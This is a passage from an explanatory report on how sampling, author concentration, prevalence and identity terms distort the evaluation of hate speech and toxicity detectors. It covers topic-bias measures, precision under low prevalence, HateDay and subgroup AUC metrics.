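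To correct this, they limited each user to 250 tweets per label and added hateful tweets from Davidson and colleagues' dataset, with the same limit. They tested the two detectors on Basile and colleagues' tweets about women and immigrants. The F1 score for hateful tweets rose from 21 to 53 for one detector and from 22 to 62 for the other.

The gain is smaller than it looks, because 42% of the test tweets were hateful, so a program that flagged every tweet would score 59. Macro F1, which also counts harmless tweets, rose by only 4 and 7 points. A limit per author is still sensible, but the experiment doesn't show how much it helps, because it also added hateful tweets from a new source when it limited prolific users.

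Few datasets seem to be this concentrated. Wich and colleagues found no similar problem in the three other English datasets and three Arabic ones for which they had author data. However, they could usually examine only tweets that were still online, and 37% to 58% of the tweets in the English datasets they could check had disappeared. If Twitter had suspended the most prolific hateful accounts, the researchers would have missed them.

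### Comparing topics with search words

Ousidhoum, Song and Yeung (2020), in *Comparative Evaluation of Label-Agnostic Selection Bias in Multilingual Hate Speech Datasets*, proposed two measures, B1 and B2, of how closely a dataset's topics resemble the words used to collect hate speech. Neither needs any labels. The procedure has three steps:

1. A topic model, which groups words that tend to occur in the same posts, divides the dataset into a chosen number of topics and lists the main words of each.
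2. Word embeddings supply a similarity score, Sim, for every pair of one topic word and one search word. Identical words score 1.
3. B1 averages all the scores within each topic, while B2 takes only the highest. Both then average the results across topics.

If *T* is the set of topics, each topic *t* has *n* words *w*, and there are *m* search words *k*, the formulas are

B1 = (1 / |*T*|) Σₜ [ (1 / *nm*) Σ_w Σ_k Sim(*w*, *k*) ]

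B2 = (1 / |*T*|) Σₜ max Sim(*w*, *k*)

Suppose the search words are "migrant" and "refugee", and the model finds two topics with two words each. The similarity scores below are invented.

| Topic | Word | Similarity to "migrant" | Similarity to "refugee" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | migrant | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | border | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | football | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | goal | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The average similarity is 0.675 for the first topic and 0.1 for the second, so B1 is about 0.39. The highest similarity is 1.0 for the first and 0.1 for the second, so B2 is 0.55.

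A team can calculate both measures after each round of searching, before paying anyone to label posts. If B2 is close to 1, nearly every topic contains a search word or a very similar word, and the team may want to collect posts in other ways.

The measures don't use labels or author information, so they can't show whether a topic is associated with hate or whether one person wrote most of the posts. They would also miss the football problem. "Football" was not a search term and is not similar to most of the search terms, so a topic about football would probably lower B1 and make the dataset look less biased.

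The scores also depend on the number of topics and the number of words per topic. For a French dataset, B1 was 0.34 with two topics, 0.21 with seven and 0.37 with 100. B2 tends to rise as each topic gets more words, because at least one of those words is then more likely to match a search word. There is no agreed score above which a dataset counts as biased.

Ousidhoum and colleagues' own results are a further reason to doubt B1. They calculated it with search words about origin, religion and gender. The scores were 0.95, 0.82 and 0.82 for Waseem and Hovy's dataset, and 0.94, 0.80 and 0.80 for Founta and colleagues' mostly random one. Ousidhoum and colleagues took such results as a sign that the datasets are alike, but the PMI lists for these two are very different, so it seems more likely that B1 can't distinguish them. The measures are best for comparing successive versions of one dataset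 with the same settings.

### Whether the search or the source causes the skew

Wiegand and colleagues compared finished datasets, which differ in much more than how researchers chose the posts. The posts come from Wikipedia, Twitter, Facebook and elsewhere. Different people labelled them under different rules, and the datasets range in size from 1,525 to 312,737 posts. Any of these differences could make abuse easier or harder to detect.

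Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, compared different kinds of samples drawn from the same labelled collection. They first used comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, then repeated the experiment with comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform. From each collection, they drew three random samples of 20,000 posts and three samples of posts containing topic words such as "immigration", "muslim" and "feminism". From Civil Comments, they also drew samples of posts containing "Trump". Within each collection, they changed only the way of choosing posts and kept the source, labelling rules, sample size and classifier the same.

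| Source | Posts chosen by | Abusive share | F1 for abusive posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Chance | 9.5% | 65.6 |
| Wikipedia | Topic words | 6.2% | 52.0 |
| Civil Comments | Chance | 8.1% | 33.7 |
| Civil Comments | Topic words | 9.3% | 28.9 |
| Civil Comments | "Trump" | 13.6% | 38.9 |

Sampling posts by topic words instead of at random lowered the F1 for abusive posts by about 14 points on Wikipedia and 5 on Civil Comments. The F1 differed by 32 points between the two random samples. Razo and Kübler concluded that the source of the text can affect the results more than the sampling method does.

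The conclusion is reasonable, but the reported difference of about 1% understates the effect of sampling and doesn't match these F1 scores. The 32-point gap isn't due to the source alone, because the two collections have different labels. Part of the 14-point drop on Wikipedia may come from the lower share of abusive posts, which tends to reduce F1.

The experiment also can't show whether topic words teach a classifier misleading associations. Razo and Kübler trained and tested each classifier on the same kind of sample, so a false association would have helped it in testing as well as in training. They left it to future work to train on one kind of sample and test on another. Their results therefore don't contradict the football test.

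Wiegand and colleagues compared explicit and implicit abuse using a lexicon of supposedly abusive words, but it matched 77% of the harmless Wikipedia comments in a random sample. Three native speakers checked a smaller version of it and rejected many entries, including "aloof" and "gossip". The claim that only 44% of the abusive tweets in Waseem and Hovy's dataset contain an abusive word is therefore uncertain, and the true share is probably lower.

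### Misleading words without a keyword search

Avoiding keyword searches doesn't remove all misleading words. In *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, Ramponi and Tonelli (2022) chose four datasets from Reddit, Twitter, Gab and Stormfront because their makers had mostly avoided keyword searches. They ranked words by PMI on each platform, averaged the results, and had two people classify the top 200 words and word fragments.

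Some words were likely to be signs of hate anywhere, such as slurs, "disgusting" and "filthy". Others were misleading, including identity terms such as "muslims", "jews" and "women", and ordinary words such as "people", "country" and "kids". Even in a random sample, an identity term can predict hate, because hateful posts usually mention a group and most other posts don't.

Averaging across platforms helped identify words specific to one platform. "RT", which marks a retweet, was among the ten strongest signs of hate on Twitter but was not in the combined top ten.

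Ramponi and Tonelli then tried removing the misleading identity terms from the training data or replacing them all with one placeholder. The placeholder reduced false positives more. For a detector trained on Twitter and tested on Stormfront, the false positive rate on posts with these terms fell from 40% to 22% with removal and to 12% with the placeholder. But macro F1 fell too, from 67.7 to 67.0 with removal and to 63.1 with the placeholder. Treating the ordinary misleading words the same way gave mixed results. Editing words out of a finished dataset is therefore a partial remedy, and collecting a better sample is preferable if the team still can.

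In *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) examined skewed topics among harmless posts. They used a topic model to sort about 160,000 Wikipedia comments into 20 topics, and judged from the main words that 11 topics were specific to Wikipedia, such as editing and copyright. These 11 topics contained 54% of the comments. Removing them from the training data left macro F1 on other Wikipedia comments at 0.89 and raised it on tweets from 0.89 to 0.90. The dataset's creators could have identified these topics before paying for labels and saved about half the cost.

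More recent models may depend less on a particular dataset. Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026), in *Self-Train, Then Buy*, trained BERT on one of three datasets (Davidson and colleagues', Basile and colleagues' and HateXplain) and tested it on another, in all six combinations. They measured AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random hateful post above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. BERT averaged 0.672, while the language model Llama 3 averaged 0.874 with only a prompt and two examples from outside the datasets.

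A prompted model can't learn false associations from a dataset it wasn't trained on, which may explain part of the gap. Llama 3 is also much larger, and its original training data may have included some of these public datasets. The comparison was easier than real moderation because the researchers left out many posts that were offensive but not hateful.

Language models can also introduce their own associations. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) describes a classifier built on a language model's embeddings that tended to flag harmless tweets about immigration or Jewish people. A skewed test set can hide or exaggerate such errors, so even a team that plans to use a prompted model should check its dataset.

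### Checks to run before releasing a dataset

The team should first rank words by their PMI with each label, leaving out any word that fewer than about ten authors used. Two people should then mark the words they wouldn't expect to signal hate. Ramponi and Tonelli recommend publishing at least the top ten words for each label, with the label's definition and the calculation method.

If a word is skewed toward abusive posts, Wiegand and colleagues suggest adding randomly chosen posts that contain it, since most will be harmless. To bring the abusive share of posts containing "Jew" in Warner and Hirschberg's dataset down to the 14.3% average, a team would have to add nearly 1,200 harmless posts to the existing 256.

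Next, the team should delete the search words from the posts, retrain a simple classifier and compare the scores. It should delete the neutral terms and the insults in separate runs, because a drop after deleting insults is normal. It should also try deleting random words that are equally common, to see how much the score falls when any words are missing. A large drop after deleting only the neutral terms means that the classifier relies on how the team searched.

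The next step is to count posts per author for each label and calculate the effective number of authors. Limiting the number of posts per author before labelling avoids paying to label posts that the team will later discard. All of an author's posts should go in either the training set or the test set. The team can replace each username with a random number so that others can check this. Arango and colleagues could not get author information for Basile and colleagues' dataset, partly because of European privacy law. In such cases, a table showing how many authors wrote one post, two posts and so on is better than nothing.

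The next step is to compare the labels for each search term. In the invented example below, 20% of all posts in the dataset are hateful. In each row, all the posts by the busiest account are hateful.

| Term | Posts | Hateful | Posts by the busiest account | Hateful share | Hateful share without that account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Muslim" | 400 | 80 | 10 | 20% | 18% |
| "mosque" | 60 | 45 | 40 | 75% | 25% |
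| "hijabi" | 50 | 30 | 2 | 60% | 58% |

One user account causes most of the skew for "mosque", so a limit on posts per author would remove most of it. The skew for "hijabi" has a different cause, which may be that the posts are hateful or that the labellers reacted to the word itself. To find out which, the team can hide the term and ask new labellers to judge a sample of the posts.

Labellers can read hate into a topic. One tweet with the cooking show's hashtag called something horrible and mentioned lemon tarts. Waseem and Hovy labelled it sexist, but an outside reviewer disagreed. The team should also compare the labels for each term in the training and test sets. Shubeli and colleagues made their own split of Basile and colleagues' training data because tweets with certain words and hashtags were labelled hateful at different rates in the official training and test sets.

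The last check is to test a classifier on another dataset. When trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets, Wiegand and colleagues' classifier scored 80.5 on those tweets but between 53 and 62 on the other five datasets. When trained on Founta and colleagues' tweets, it scored 87.3 on those tweets and 84.7 on the Wikipedia comments. A different definition of hate or a different platform can also lower the score, so the team should read some of the errors before blaming the sample. A good score is reassuring only if the second dataset was collected with different search terms, since two teams that searched for the same words may have collected the same skew.

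*When Benchmarks Mislead* adds a check on length, because a detector can learn that posts with one label are longer. In Waseem and Hovy's dataset, racist tweets averaged 60 characters, not counting spaces, and harmless ones 48, although adding length as a feature didn't improve their classifier's score. When no suitable second dataset exists, a team can copy the football test by collecting a few hundred new posts that contain a suspicious word, running the classifier on them, and reading what it flags.

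## How sampling changes a detector's test score

A test score depends on both the detector and the posts in the test. Even a dataset with no skewed topics or dominant authors can make a detector look far more accurate than it would be on a real platform, because hateful posts are much more common in the dataset.

### Precision when hate is rare

A detector's precision is the share of the posts it flags that are really hateful. It depends on the prevalence *p*, the false positive rate *f* and the detection rate *d*, which is the share of hateful posts that the detector flags. The detector correctly flags a share *pd* of all posts and wrongly flags a share (1 − *p*)*f*, so

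precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The table applies this to an invented detector that catches 80% of hateful posts and flags 5% of the others.

| | Keyword sample | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Prevalence | 33% | 0.7% |
| Hateful posts | 33,000 | 700 |
| Correctly flagged | 26,400 | 560 |
| Other posts | 67,000 | 99,300 |
| Wrongly flagged | 3,350 | 4,965 |
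| Precision | 89% | 10% |

The detector makes errors at the same rates in both samples. But the random sample has about 142 harmless posts for every hateful one, so wrong flags outnumber correct ones by nearly nine to one. For half of its flags to be correct in the random sample, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.56%. F1 combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with the detection rate, so it also falls, from 84 to 18.

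*Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) describes how such inflated scores arise in many fields. Researchers often keep every example of the rare class and discard most examples of the common one, then report precision as if the resulting mix matched real data. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) recommends plotting a detector's precision against prevalence. For a classifier that catches 60% of cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, the formula gives a precision of 81% at a prevalence of 0.7%, but 49% at the 0.16% found on Nigerian Twitter.

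Estimates of prevalence can go wrong in the same way. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested Zephyr, an open language model, on tweets of which 43.0% were hateful. Zephyr also labelled 43.0% as hateful, but only because its errors happened to cancel out. It missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others. With the same error rates on a sample where 0.7% of tweets were hateful, Zephyr would label about 24% as hateful.

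### Why average precision falls too

Precision depends on the threshold score above which a detector flags a post. Average precision does not require choosing a threshold. To calculate it, researchers rank the posts by the detector's score, from highest to lowest. At each hateful post, they find the share of hateful posts among those ranked up to and including it, then average these shares.

Suppose a detector ranks ten posts, and the second and fourth are the only hateful ones. Half of the first two posts are hateful, and so are half of the first four, so average precision is 50%. Now suppose the sample contains ten times as many harmless posts with the same spread of scores. Ten of them rank above the first hateful post and another ten fall between the two, so the hateful posts rank 11th and 22nd. Average precision drops to 9%, although the detector is no worse at telling hateful posts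 from harmless ones.

AUC, the ranking measure from the comparison of BERT and Llama 3, is 0.81 in both cases. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) explains that the ratio of hateful to harmless posts affects the curve behind average precision but not the one behind AUC. AUC is therefore better for comparing samples with different prevalence, but it gives little idea of how many wrongly flagged posts moderators would have to read.

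A low average precision can still be a good result when few posts are hateful. If a detector flags every post, its precision equals the prevalence, which is the share of posts that are hateful, as *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) points out. A random ranking has about the same precision at every cutoff. An average precision of 10% is therefore poor if 8% of posts are hateful, but fairly good if 0.1% are.

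### Newer detectors on one day of tweets

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation on Twitter*, tested GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model, on random tweets. It caught a large share of the hate only with very low precision. This may be partly because the prompt defined hate to include subtle negativity towards a group, while the human labellers' definition required a direct attack or the encouragement of violence. Newer language models may do better.

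The tweets came from a collection of all 375 million public tweets posted in the 24 hours starting on September 21, 2022. The collection captured each tweet about ten minutes after it appeared, so moderators had little time to remove anything. Tonneau and colleagues drew 30,000 original tweets in each of eight languages and another 30,000 from each of four countries where people mostly tweet in English. Three native speakers labelled each tweet. Of the 360,000 tweets, 1,035 were hateful under Twitter's policy at the time.

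The researchers also tested Perspective and up to five popular open detectors for each language or country. The table gives the average precision of the best one, which was Perspective everywhere except the United States.

| Language or country | Hateful tweets | Prevalence | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 0.60% | 31% |
| Turkish | 151 | 0.50% | 2% |
| Spanish | 97 | 0.32% | 28% |
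| Arabic | 76 | 0.25% | 8% |
| German | 74 | 0.25% | 12% |
| English | 58 | 0.19% | 11% |
| Indonesian | 37 | 0.12% | 8% |
| Portuguese | 32 | 0.11% | 21% |
| India | 167 | 0.56% | 28% |
| Kenya | 59 | 0.20% | 10% |
| United States | 52 | 0.17% | 7% |
| Nigeria | 51 | 0.17% | 5% |

All of these scores are far above what a random ranking would get, but prevalence can't explain the differences between them. Hate was nearly five times as common in Turkish as in Portuguese, which should have raised the Turkish score. Disagreement among labellers is also an unlikely cause, because they agreed more on Turkish tweets than on those in any other language. The Portuguese score is imprecise because it is based on 32 hateful tweets, but a gap of 19 points probably reflects a real weakness in Turkish.

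The detectors were more useful for ranking tweets than for removing them automatically. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. A moderator who read that 3.2% would find that roughly one tweet in 22 was hateful. In a dataset where 33% of posts were hateful, the same detection and false positive rates would give a precision of about 89%.

Many of the false alarms were insults or swearing that attacked no protected group. These made up an average of 38% of the top-scoring 0.5% of tweets. Other false alarms quoted hate speech to discuss it.

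### HateDay and the usual tests

HateDay, which Tonneau and colleagues built earlier from the same day's tweets, compares detectors' scores on random tweets with their scores on the tests researchers normally use. It has 240,000 tweets, 20,000 for each of the same eight languages and four countries. The detectors date from 2024 or earlier.

| Test | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| HateDay | 9.4% |
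| Academic datasets | 40% |
| Functional tests | 87.2% |

Functional tests are sets of short examples, such as HateCheck, that each check one skill.

The average prevalence in HateDay was 0.7%, more than twice the 0.29% in the later study. The two studies differ mainly in how they define hate. HateDay includes political hate, while the later study followed Twitter's policy, which didn't list political groups among those it protected. If prevalence fell from 0.7% to 0.29%, the precision of the detector that catches 80% of hate and flags 5% of other posts would fall from 10% to about 4%. Changing the definition of hate can therefore change a detector's score a great deal, even if the detector and the tweets stay the same.

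### How much of the gap comes from keyword sampling

Part of the fall from 40% to 9.4% comes from the difference in prevalence, so it doesn't measure how much harder real hate speech is to detect. A random ranking would score about 0.7% on HateDay but about 67% on HateCheck, where roughly two-thirds of the cases are hateful. The 87.2% on functional tests is therefore much less impressive than it looks.

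Prevalence could have a large effect on a detector's average precision, as the rough estimates in the table show. They assume that the detector's scores for hateful and harmless posts follow two bell curves of equal width, and that its average precision on an academic dataset is 40%. The table gives the same detector's estimated average precision on a random sample in which 0.7% of posts are hateful.

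| Prevalence in the academic dataset | Average precision on the random sample |
|---|---|
| 5% | 12% |
| 10% | 6% |
| 20% | 2% |

If about 6% of the academic posts were hateful, the difference in prevalence alone would produce a score close to the 9.4% in HateDay. Many academic datasets have a higher share of hateful posts, which would make the predicted score even lower. The calculation is simplified, because real scores don't follow neat bell curves and an average over many detectors behaves differently from a single detector. But it shows that the gap could exist even if the hateful posts in HateDay were no harder to detect.

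Test sets also differ in their definitions and labellers, which can affect scores at least as much as sampling does. For Nigeria, the detectors in the 2026 study apparently included the one from NaijaHate, which had scored 33.7% on random Nigerian tweets. Perspective came first on the new sample with about 5%, so the NaijaHate detector can't have scored higher than that. Both samples had 30,000 random tweets and almost the same prevalence, so the drop must have other causes, such as different labelling rules or a different mix of tweets.

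Samples can also differ in the age of their posts. *Hatevolution* (2025) tested 20 language models and found that fixed hate speech tests and tests that account for changes in language over time gave conflicting results.

Keyword sampling also changes which posts are in the test, which has two opposite effects on the score. The hateful posts are often more explicit and therefore easier to detect. But the harmless posts all contain an identity term, an insult or some other search word, so detectors are more likely to flag them than harmless posts chosen at random. The invented example below includes both effects.

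| | Keyword sample | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 33% | 0.7% |
| Detection rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 1% |
| Precision | 82% | 30% |

*Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) proposes restating precision at a common prevalence. To convert a score from prevalence *p* to prevalence *q*, researchers multiply the number of false positives by

*p*(1 − *q*) / (*q*(1 − *p*))

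and recalculate precision. In this example, they would multiply the false positives in the keyword sample by about 70 and get a precision of 6%. The true figure is 30%, because the conversion assumes that random harmless posts are as difficult as harmless posts with search words. Calibration is useful for comparing two similar samples, but it can't replace a random one.

The NaijaHate results suggest that this happens with real posts. The bell-curve calculation uses the Nigerian detector's score on held-out training posts to predict about 8% on random tweets, far below the 33.7% that Tonneau and colleagues measured.

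Keyword sampling probably accounts for much of the gap in HateDay, because it is a major reason hate is so common in academic datasets. The averages don't show whether it also makes the hateful posts easier to detect, or exactly how much of the gap it explains. To measure its share, a team would need to draw a keyword sample and a random sample from the same pool, have the same people label both under the same rules, and compare detection rates and false positive rates separately.

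### Matching the targets that people attack

Tonneau and colleagues found that researchers had studied political hate too little, given how often it appeared in HateDay. Detectors did better where the targets in academic datasets matched those in the random tweets, with a correlation of 0.76 across the 12 languages and countries. Performance did not correlate significantly with the amount of academic data available.

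With only 12 points, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.33 to 0.93. A correlation with the amount of data would have to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect. The 12 points also aren't fully independent, since the English sample and the four country samples largely share a language and a set of detectors. Prevalence varied widely between the 12 samples, which by itself affects average precision.

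The finding is a good reason to check a dataset's targets against a random sample. It doesn't show that adding political hate to the training data would improve a detector, because languages with well-matched datasets may also have better language models or hate that is easier to recognise.

### Why a random sample can't compare most groups

HateDay gives a realistic overall score, but its samples have too few hateful tweets to compare scores for most targeted groups. If a detector caught 16 of the 31 hateful tweets in the Kenyan sample, its true detection rate could be from about 33% to 70%. A group that receives a tenth of the hate in Kenya would have about three hateful tweets in that sample.

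India has the most hateful tweets, with 430. That is enough for a reasonable score for hate in India as a whole, and perhaps for hate against Muslims, but not for most other groups. The reported prevalence of 1.7% doesn't quite match this count, since it would give only 340 hateful tweets in a sample of 20,000.

Enlarging a random sample adds hateful posts slowly. The 2026 study labelled 30,000 random tweets per language or country, but seven of the 12 samples had fewer than 75 hateful tweets under the narrower definition. At the 52 cents a tweet mentioned earlier, labelling all 360,000 tweets would cost about $187,000. Comparing groups requires a second sample chosen to include enough posts about each one.

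### How to report two samples side by side

In the invented example below, a team tests one detector on a random sample of 30,000 posts and on a balanced sample with 400 hateful and 400 harmless posts about each of four religious groups.

| Sample | Hateful posts | Detection rate | Harmless posts | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 210 | 60% | 29,790 | 1% | 30% |
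| Balanced, Christians | 400 | 85% | 400 | 3% | – |
| Balanced, Muslims | 400 | 80% | 400 | 12% | – |
| Balanced, Hindus | 400 | 70% | 400 | 6% | – |
| Balanced, Jews | 400 | 75% | 400 | 10% | – |

The random sample shows that, on the platform, the detector would miss 40% of hateful posts and 70% of its flags would be wrong. The balanced sample shows that the detector flags harmless posts about Muslims four times as often as harmless posts about Christians. The false positive rate is lower in the random sample than in the balanced sample because most random posts mention no religious group.

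The table leaves out precision for the balanced sample because the team chose the share of hateful posts in that sample. Pooling its four groups would give a precision of 91%, but that figure wouldn't describe any real platform. For the same reason, the team shouldn't merge the two samples into one score unless it knows every post's inclusion probability and weights the posts accordingly.

Each rate should have a confidence interval. For the random sample, the interval is about 53% to 67% for the detection rate and 26% to 34% for precision. A balanced sample is usually too small to predict precision on a platform, even if its posts are typical. If a detector wrongly flags none of 400 harmless posts, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 0.9%. With a detection rate of 60% and a prevalence of 0.7%, precision could then be from 32% to 100%.

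The team should use the same definition, labellers and period for both samples, and fix the detector's threshold in advance using other posts. The threshold can matter more than the choice of model. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a test on 60,668 comments, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet flagged 27.1% as toxic using its own threshold. It caught 74.5% of the comments labelled toxic in the reference data and wrongly flagged 23.2% of the rest. With a threshold that flagged only 7.5% of comments, matching the share labelled toxic, those rates fell to 38.2% and 5.0%. Toxicity is broader than hate, but the same arithmetic applies. At a prevalence of 0.7%, these rates would give a precision of about 2% with the model's own threshold and 5% with the stricter one.

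The team also has to decide whether its random sample should represent what people post or what people see. In the 2026 study, 66.9% of hateful tweets received no likes, replies or shares in their first ten minutes, while the 11% with the most engagement received 80% of it. A detector could miss most hateful tweets and still catch most of the hate that people engage with, or the reverse. Tonneau and colleagues therefore drew another 15,000 tweets for each language and country, with probabilities proportional to early engagement. Such a sample can't replace the ordinary random one, because it can't include tweets with no early engagement.

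A team that can score its whole pool could use the weighted design described earlier instead of two samples. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a similar system in which a language model labels the posts. Each sample provides a daily prevalence estimate with a confidence interval and separate figures for many subgroups. This saves work, but errors like Zephyr's could badly distort the estimates, so people should check some of the model's labels.

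## Testing moderation systems and language models with identity terms

A balanced test can use real posts or sentences that researchers write for it. The aim is to find out whether a detector reacts to a group's name or to what the writer says about the group.

### How "gay" became a sign of toxicity

An early detector from Google's Jigsaw unit gave the sentence "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. Toxicity is broader than hate and includes any rude comment likely to make people leave a discussion. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues traced the error to the training data, 127,820 labelled comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They listed 51 identity terms and compared how often each appeared in toxic comments and in all comments.

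The last column of the table gives an estimate of how many comments with each term were toxic, assuming that 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set.

| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Estimated toxic share of comments with the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
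| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 12% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

Comparing toxic comments with all comments understates the difference, because the full set includes the toxic ones. "Gay" appeared in about 0.23% of non-toxic comments, so it was about 13 times as common in toxic ones. A detector trained on this data could lower its error rate by treating the word as a sign of toxicity. The estimates for rare terms are much less reliable. For example, only two or three toxic comments can have contained "heterosexual".

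### Adding harmless mentions

To correct the imbalance, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the over-represented terms. They assumed that published articles were harmless, and a check of 1,000 passages confirmed this for 99.5%. For each term, they added enough text to bring the share of toxic comments down to the average for the whole dataset. They did this separately for each range of comment lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short.

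They compared the corrected detector with the original and with a control trained on the original data plus 4,620 random passages. They trained each version ten times and tested it on ordinary comments and on 77,000 template sentences, such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything."

| Measure | Original | Random text added | Harmless mentions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
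| AUC, template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| Spread of false positive rates | 74.1 | 77.7 | 52.9 |
| Spread of miss rates | 36.7 | 36.9 | 30.7 |

The researchers calculated the spread by adding up the absolute differences between each term's error rate and the overall rate. With 50 terms, one detector's total can't exceed 50, so these figures are presumably totals across all ten training runs. If so, the terms' false positive rates differed from the overall rate by an average of about 15 percentage points before the correction and 11 points after it.

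The correction therefore removed more than a quarter of the spread in false positives with almost no loss of general accuracy. The control shows that extra text alone would not have done this. But the method helps only the terms that a team thinks to correct. Jigsaw later used it in its Perspective tool. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) compared Perspective's first and sixth versions on short comments. Scores improved for most groups but not for Black and Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no harmless text.

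### Real comments labelled for identity

For that comparison, Borkan and colleagues used a new collection of real comments, now usually called Civil Comments. The comments came from a plug-in that about 50 English-language news sites used between 2015 and 2017, according to the dataset catalogue of the software library TensorFlow. Crowd workers labelled 1.8 million comments for toxicity. For 450,000 of these, they also marked which groups the comment mentioned, choosing from 24 options such as "Hindu", "bisexual" and "physical disability".

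Because workers rather than a term list identified the mentions, a comment on "same-sex marriage" could count as a mention of gay people. But Borkan and colleagues preselected some of the 450,000 comments using models trained on earlier rounds of identity labelling, so that workers would see identity content often. A comment that mentioned a group in a way those models didn't detect was less likely to be selected. The number of labelled comments about a group is therefore a poor guide to how often readers of the news sites discussed it.

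The minimum group size also affected which groups received a score. Borkan and colleagues reported results for groups with more than 100 comments shorter than 100 characters. Jigsaw's 2019 competition on the same data scored only groups with more than 500 test comments, which left nine of the 24 identity options. The groups left out included Asian, Latino, Hindu and transgender people.

A minimum of 100 comments about each group is low. If 20 of the 100 are toxic and a detector has an AUC of 0.85 on all 100, the 95% confidence interval for the AUC runs from about 0.74 to 0.96.

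### Three measures for each group

An ordinary AUC can hide bias. If a detector raises the scores of all comments about Muslims by the same amount, it still ranks the toxic ones above the harmless ones as well as before, so its AUC for that group doesn't change. Borkan and colleagues therefore compare each group with the "background", meaning all comments that don't mention it. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 100.

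| Comments | Scores of toxic comments | Scores of harmless comments |
|---|---|---|
| About Muslims | 95, 85, 60 | 70, 50, 30 |
| Background | 90, 65, 45 | 35, 20, 10 |

Each of the three measures is the share of pairs in which the toxic comment has the higher score:

- **Subgroup AUC** compares toxic and harmless comments about the group. Eight of the nine pairs are in the right order, so it is 0.89.
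- **BPSN AUC** ("background positive, subgroup negative") compares toxic background comments with harmless comments about the group. Only six of the nine pairs are in the right order, so it is 0.67. A low value means that the detector is likely to flag harmless comments about the group.
- **BNSP AUC** ("background negative, subgroup positive") compares harmless background comments with toxic comments about the group. All nine pairs are in the right order, so it is 1.00. A low value means that the detector is likely to miss attacks on the group.

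With a threshold of 40, this detector would catch every toxic comment, but it would also flag two of the three harmless comments about Muslims and none of the harmless background comments. The AUC for all 12 comments together is 0.89, which doesn't show this difference.

On the template sentences, Perspective's first version had a BPSN AUC of 0.43 for "homosexual", 0.57 for "gay" and 0.67 for "lesbian". The value of 0.43 means that, more often than not, Perspective gave a harmless sentence with "homosexual" a higher toxicity score than a toxic sentence about another group. By the sixth version, the three values had risen to 0.91, 0.84 and 0.98.

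These measures miss shifts too small to put harmless comments above toxic ones. For "black", the BPSN AUC was 0.99 in the first version and 1.0 in the sixth. Borkan and colleagues' two further measures compare harmless comments with other harmless comments, and toxic comments with other toxic ones. Among harmless sentences, one with "black" scored higher than one about another group roughly 76% of the time in the first version and 82% in the sixth. This would matter to a moderator who reads comments in order of score.

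All of the measures depend on what kinds of comment the test includes, though not on how many of a group's comments are toxic. For example, a group whose harmless comments are mostly counter-speech will have a lower BPSN AUC than one whose harmless comments are mostly news.

### Templates, written cases and found posts

Templates avoid this problem because they use the same sentences for every group. The researchers also know the right label for each sentence, since "[term] people are gross and universally terrible" is toxic for any group.

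The results depend on which terms are on the list. Dixon and colleagues' template set includes "muslim" but not "islam", "hindu" or "atheist". It also covers few of the settings in which people mention groups, such as news reports, jokes and replies in an argument. Many of the roughly 1,540 sentences for each term are close variants of one another.

Templates are also easy to classify, and both versions of Perspective had nearly perfect scores on them for most terms. Borkan and colleagues found lower scores and larger differences between groups on real comments, although the groups with the lowest scores were broadly the same. The correction made little difference on the full set of real comments, which includes longer ones. Templates can therefore give clear warning that a detector is unfair, but a perfect score on them is weak evidence that it is fair.

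HateCheck, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, covers more kinds of sentence. Its 3,728 short cases test 29 abilities, such as recognising negation, counter-speech and reclaimed slurs. Researchers wrote the cases, many of them as templates, for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. A failure points to a specific weakness, which is hard to identify from a sample of real posts. But HateCheck has no cases about Jews, and Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues note in *Lost in Moderation* (2025) that it doesn't cover implicit hate or dialects.

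Real posts supply the missing settings, but the mix of settings differs between groups. A team can combine the two approaches by swapping one group's name for another's in real posts. The post must still make sense after the swap. Replacing "Muslims" with "Christians" in a post about Ramadan, for example, changes how plausible the post is as well as which group it mentions.

### Five commercial services in 2024

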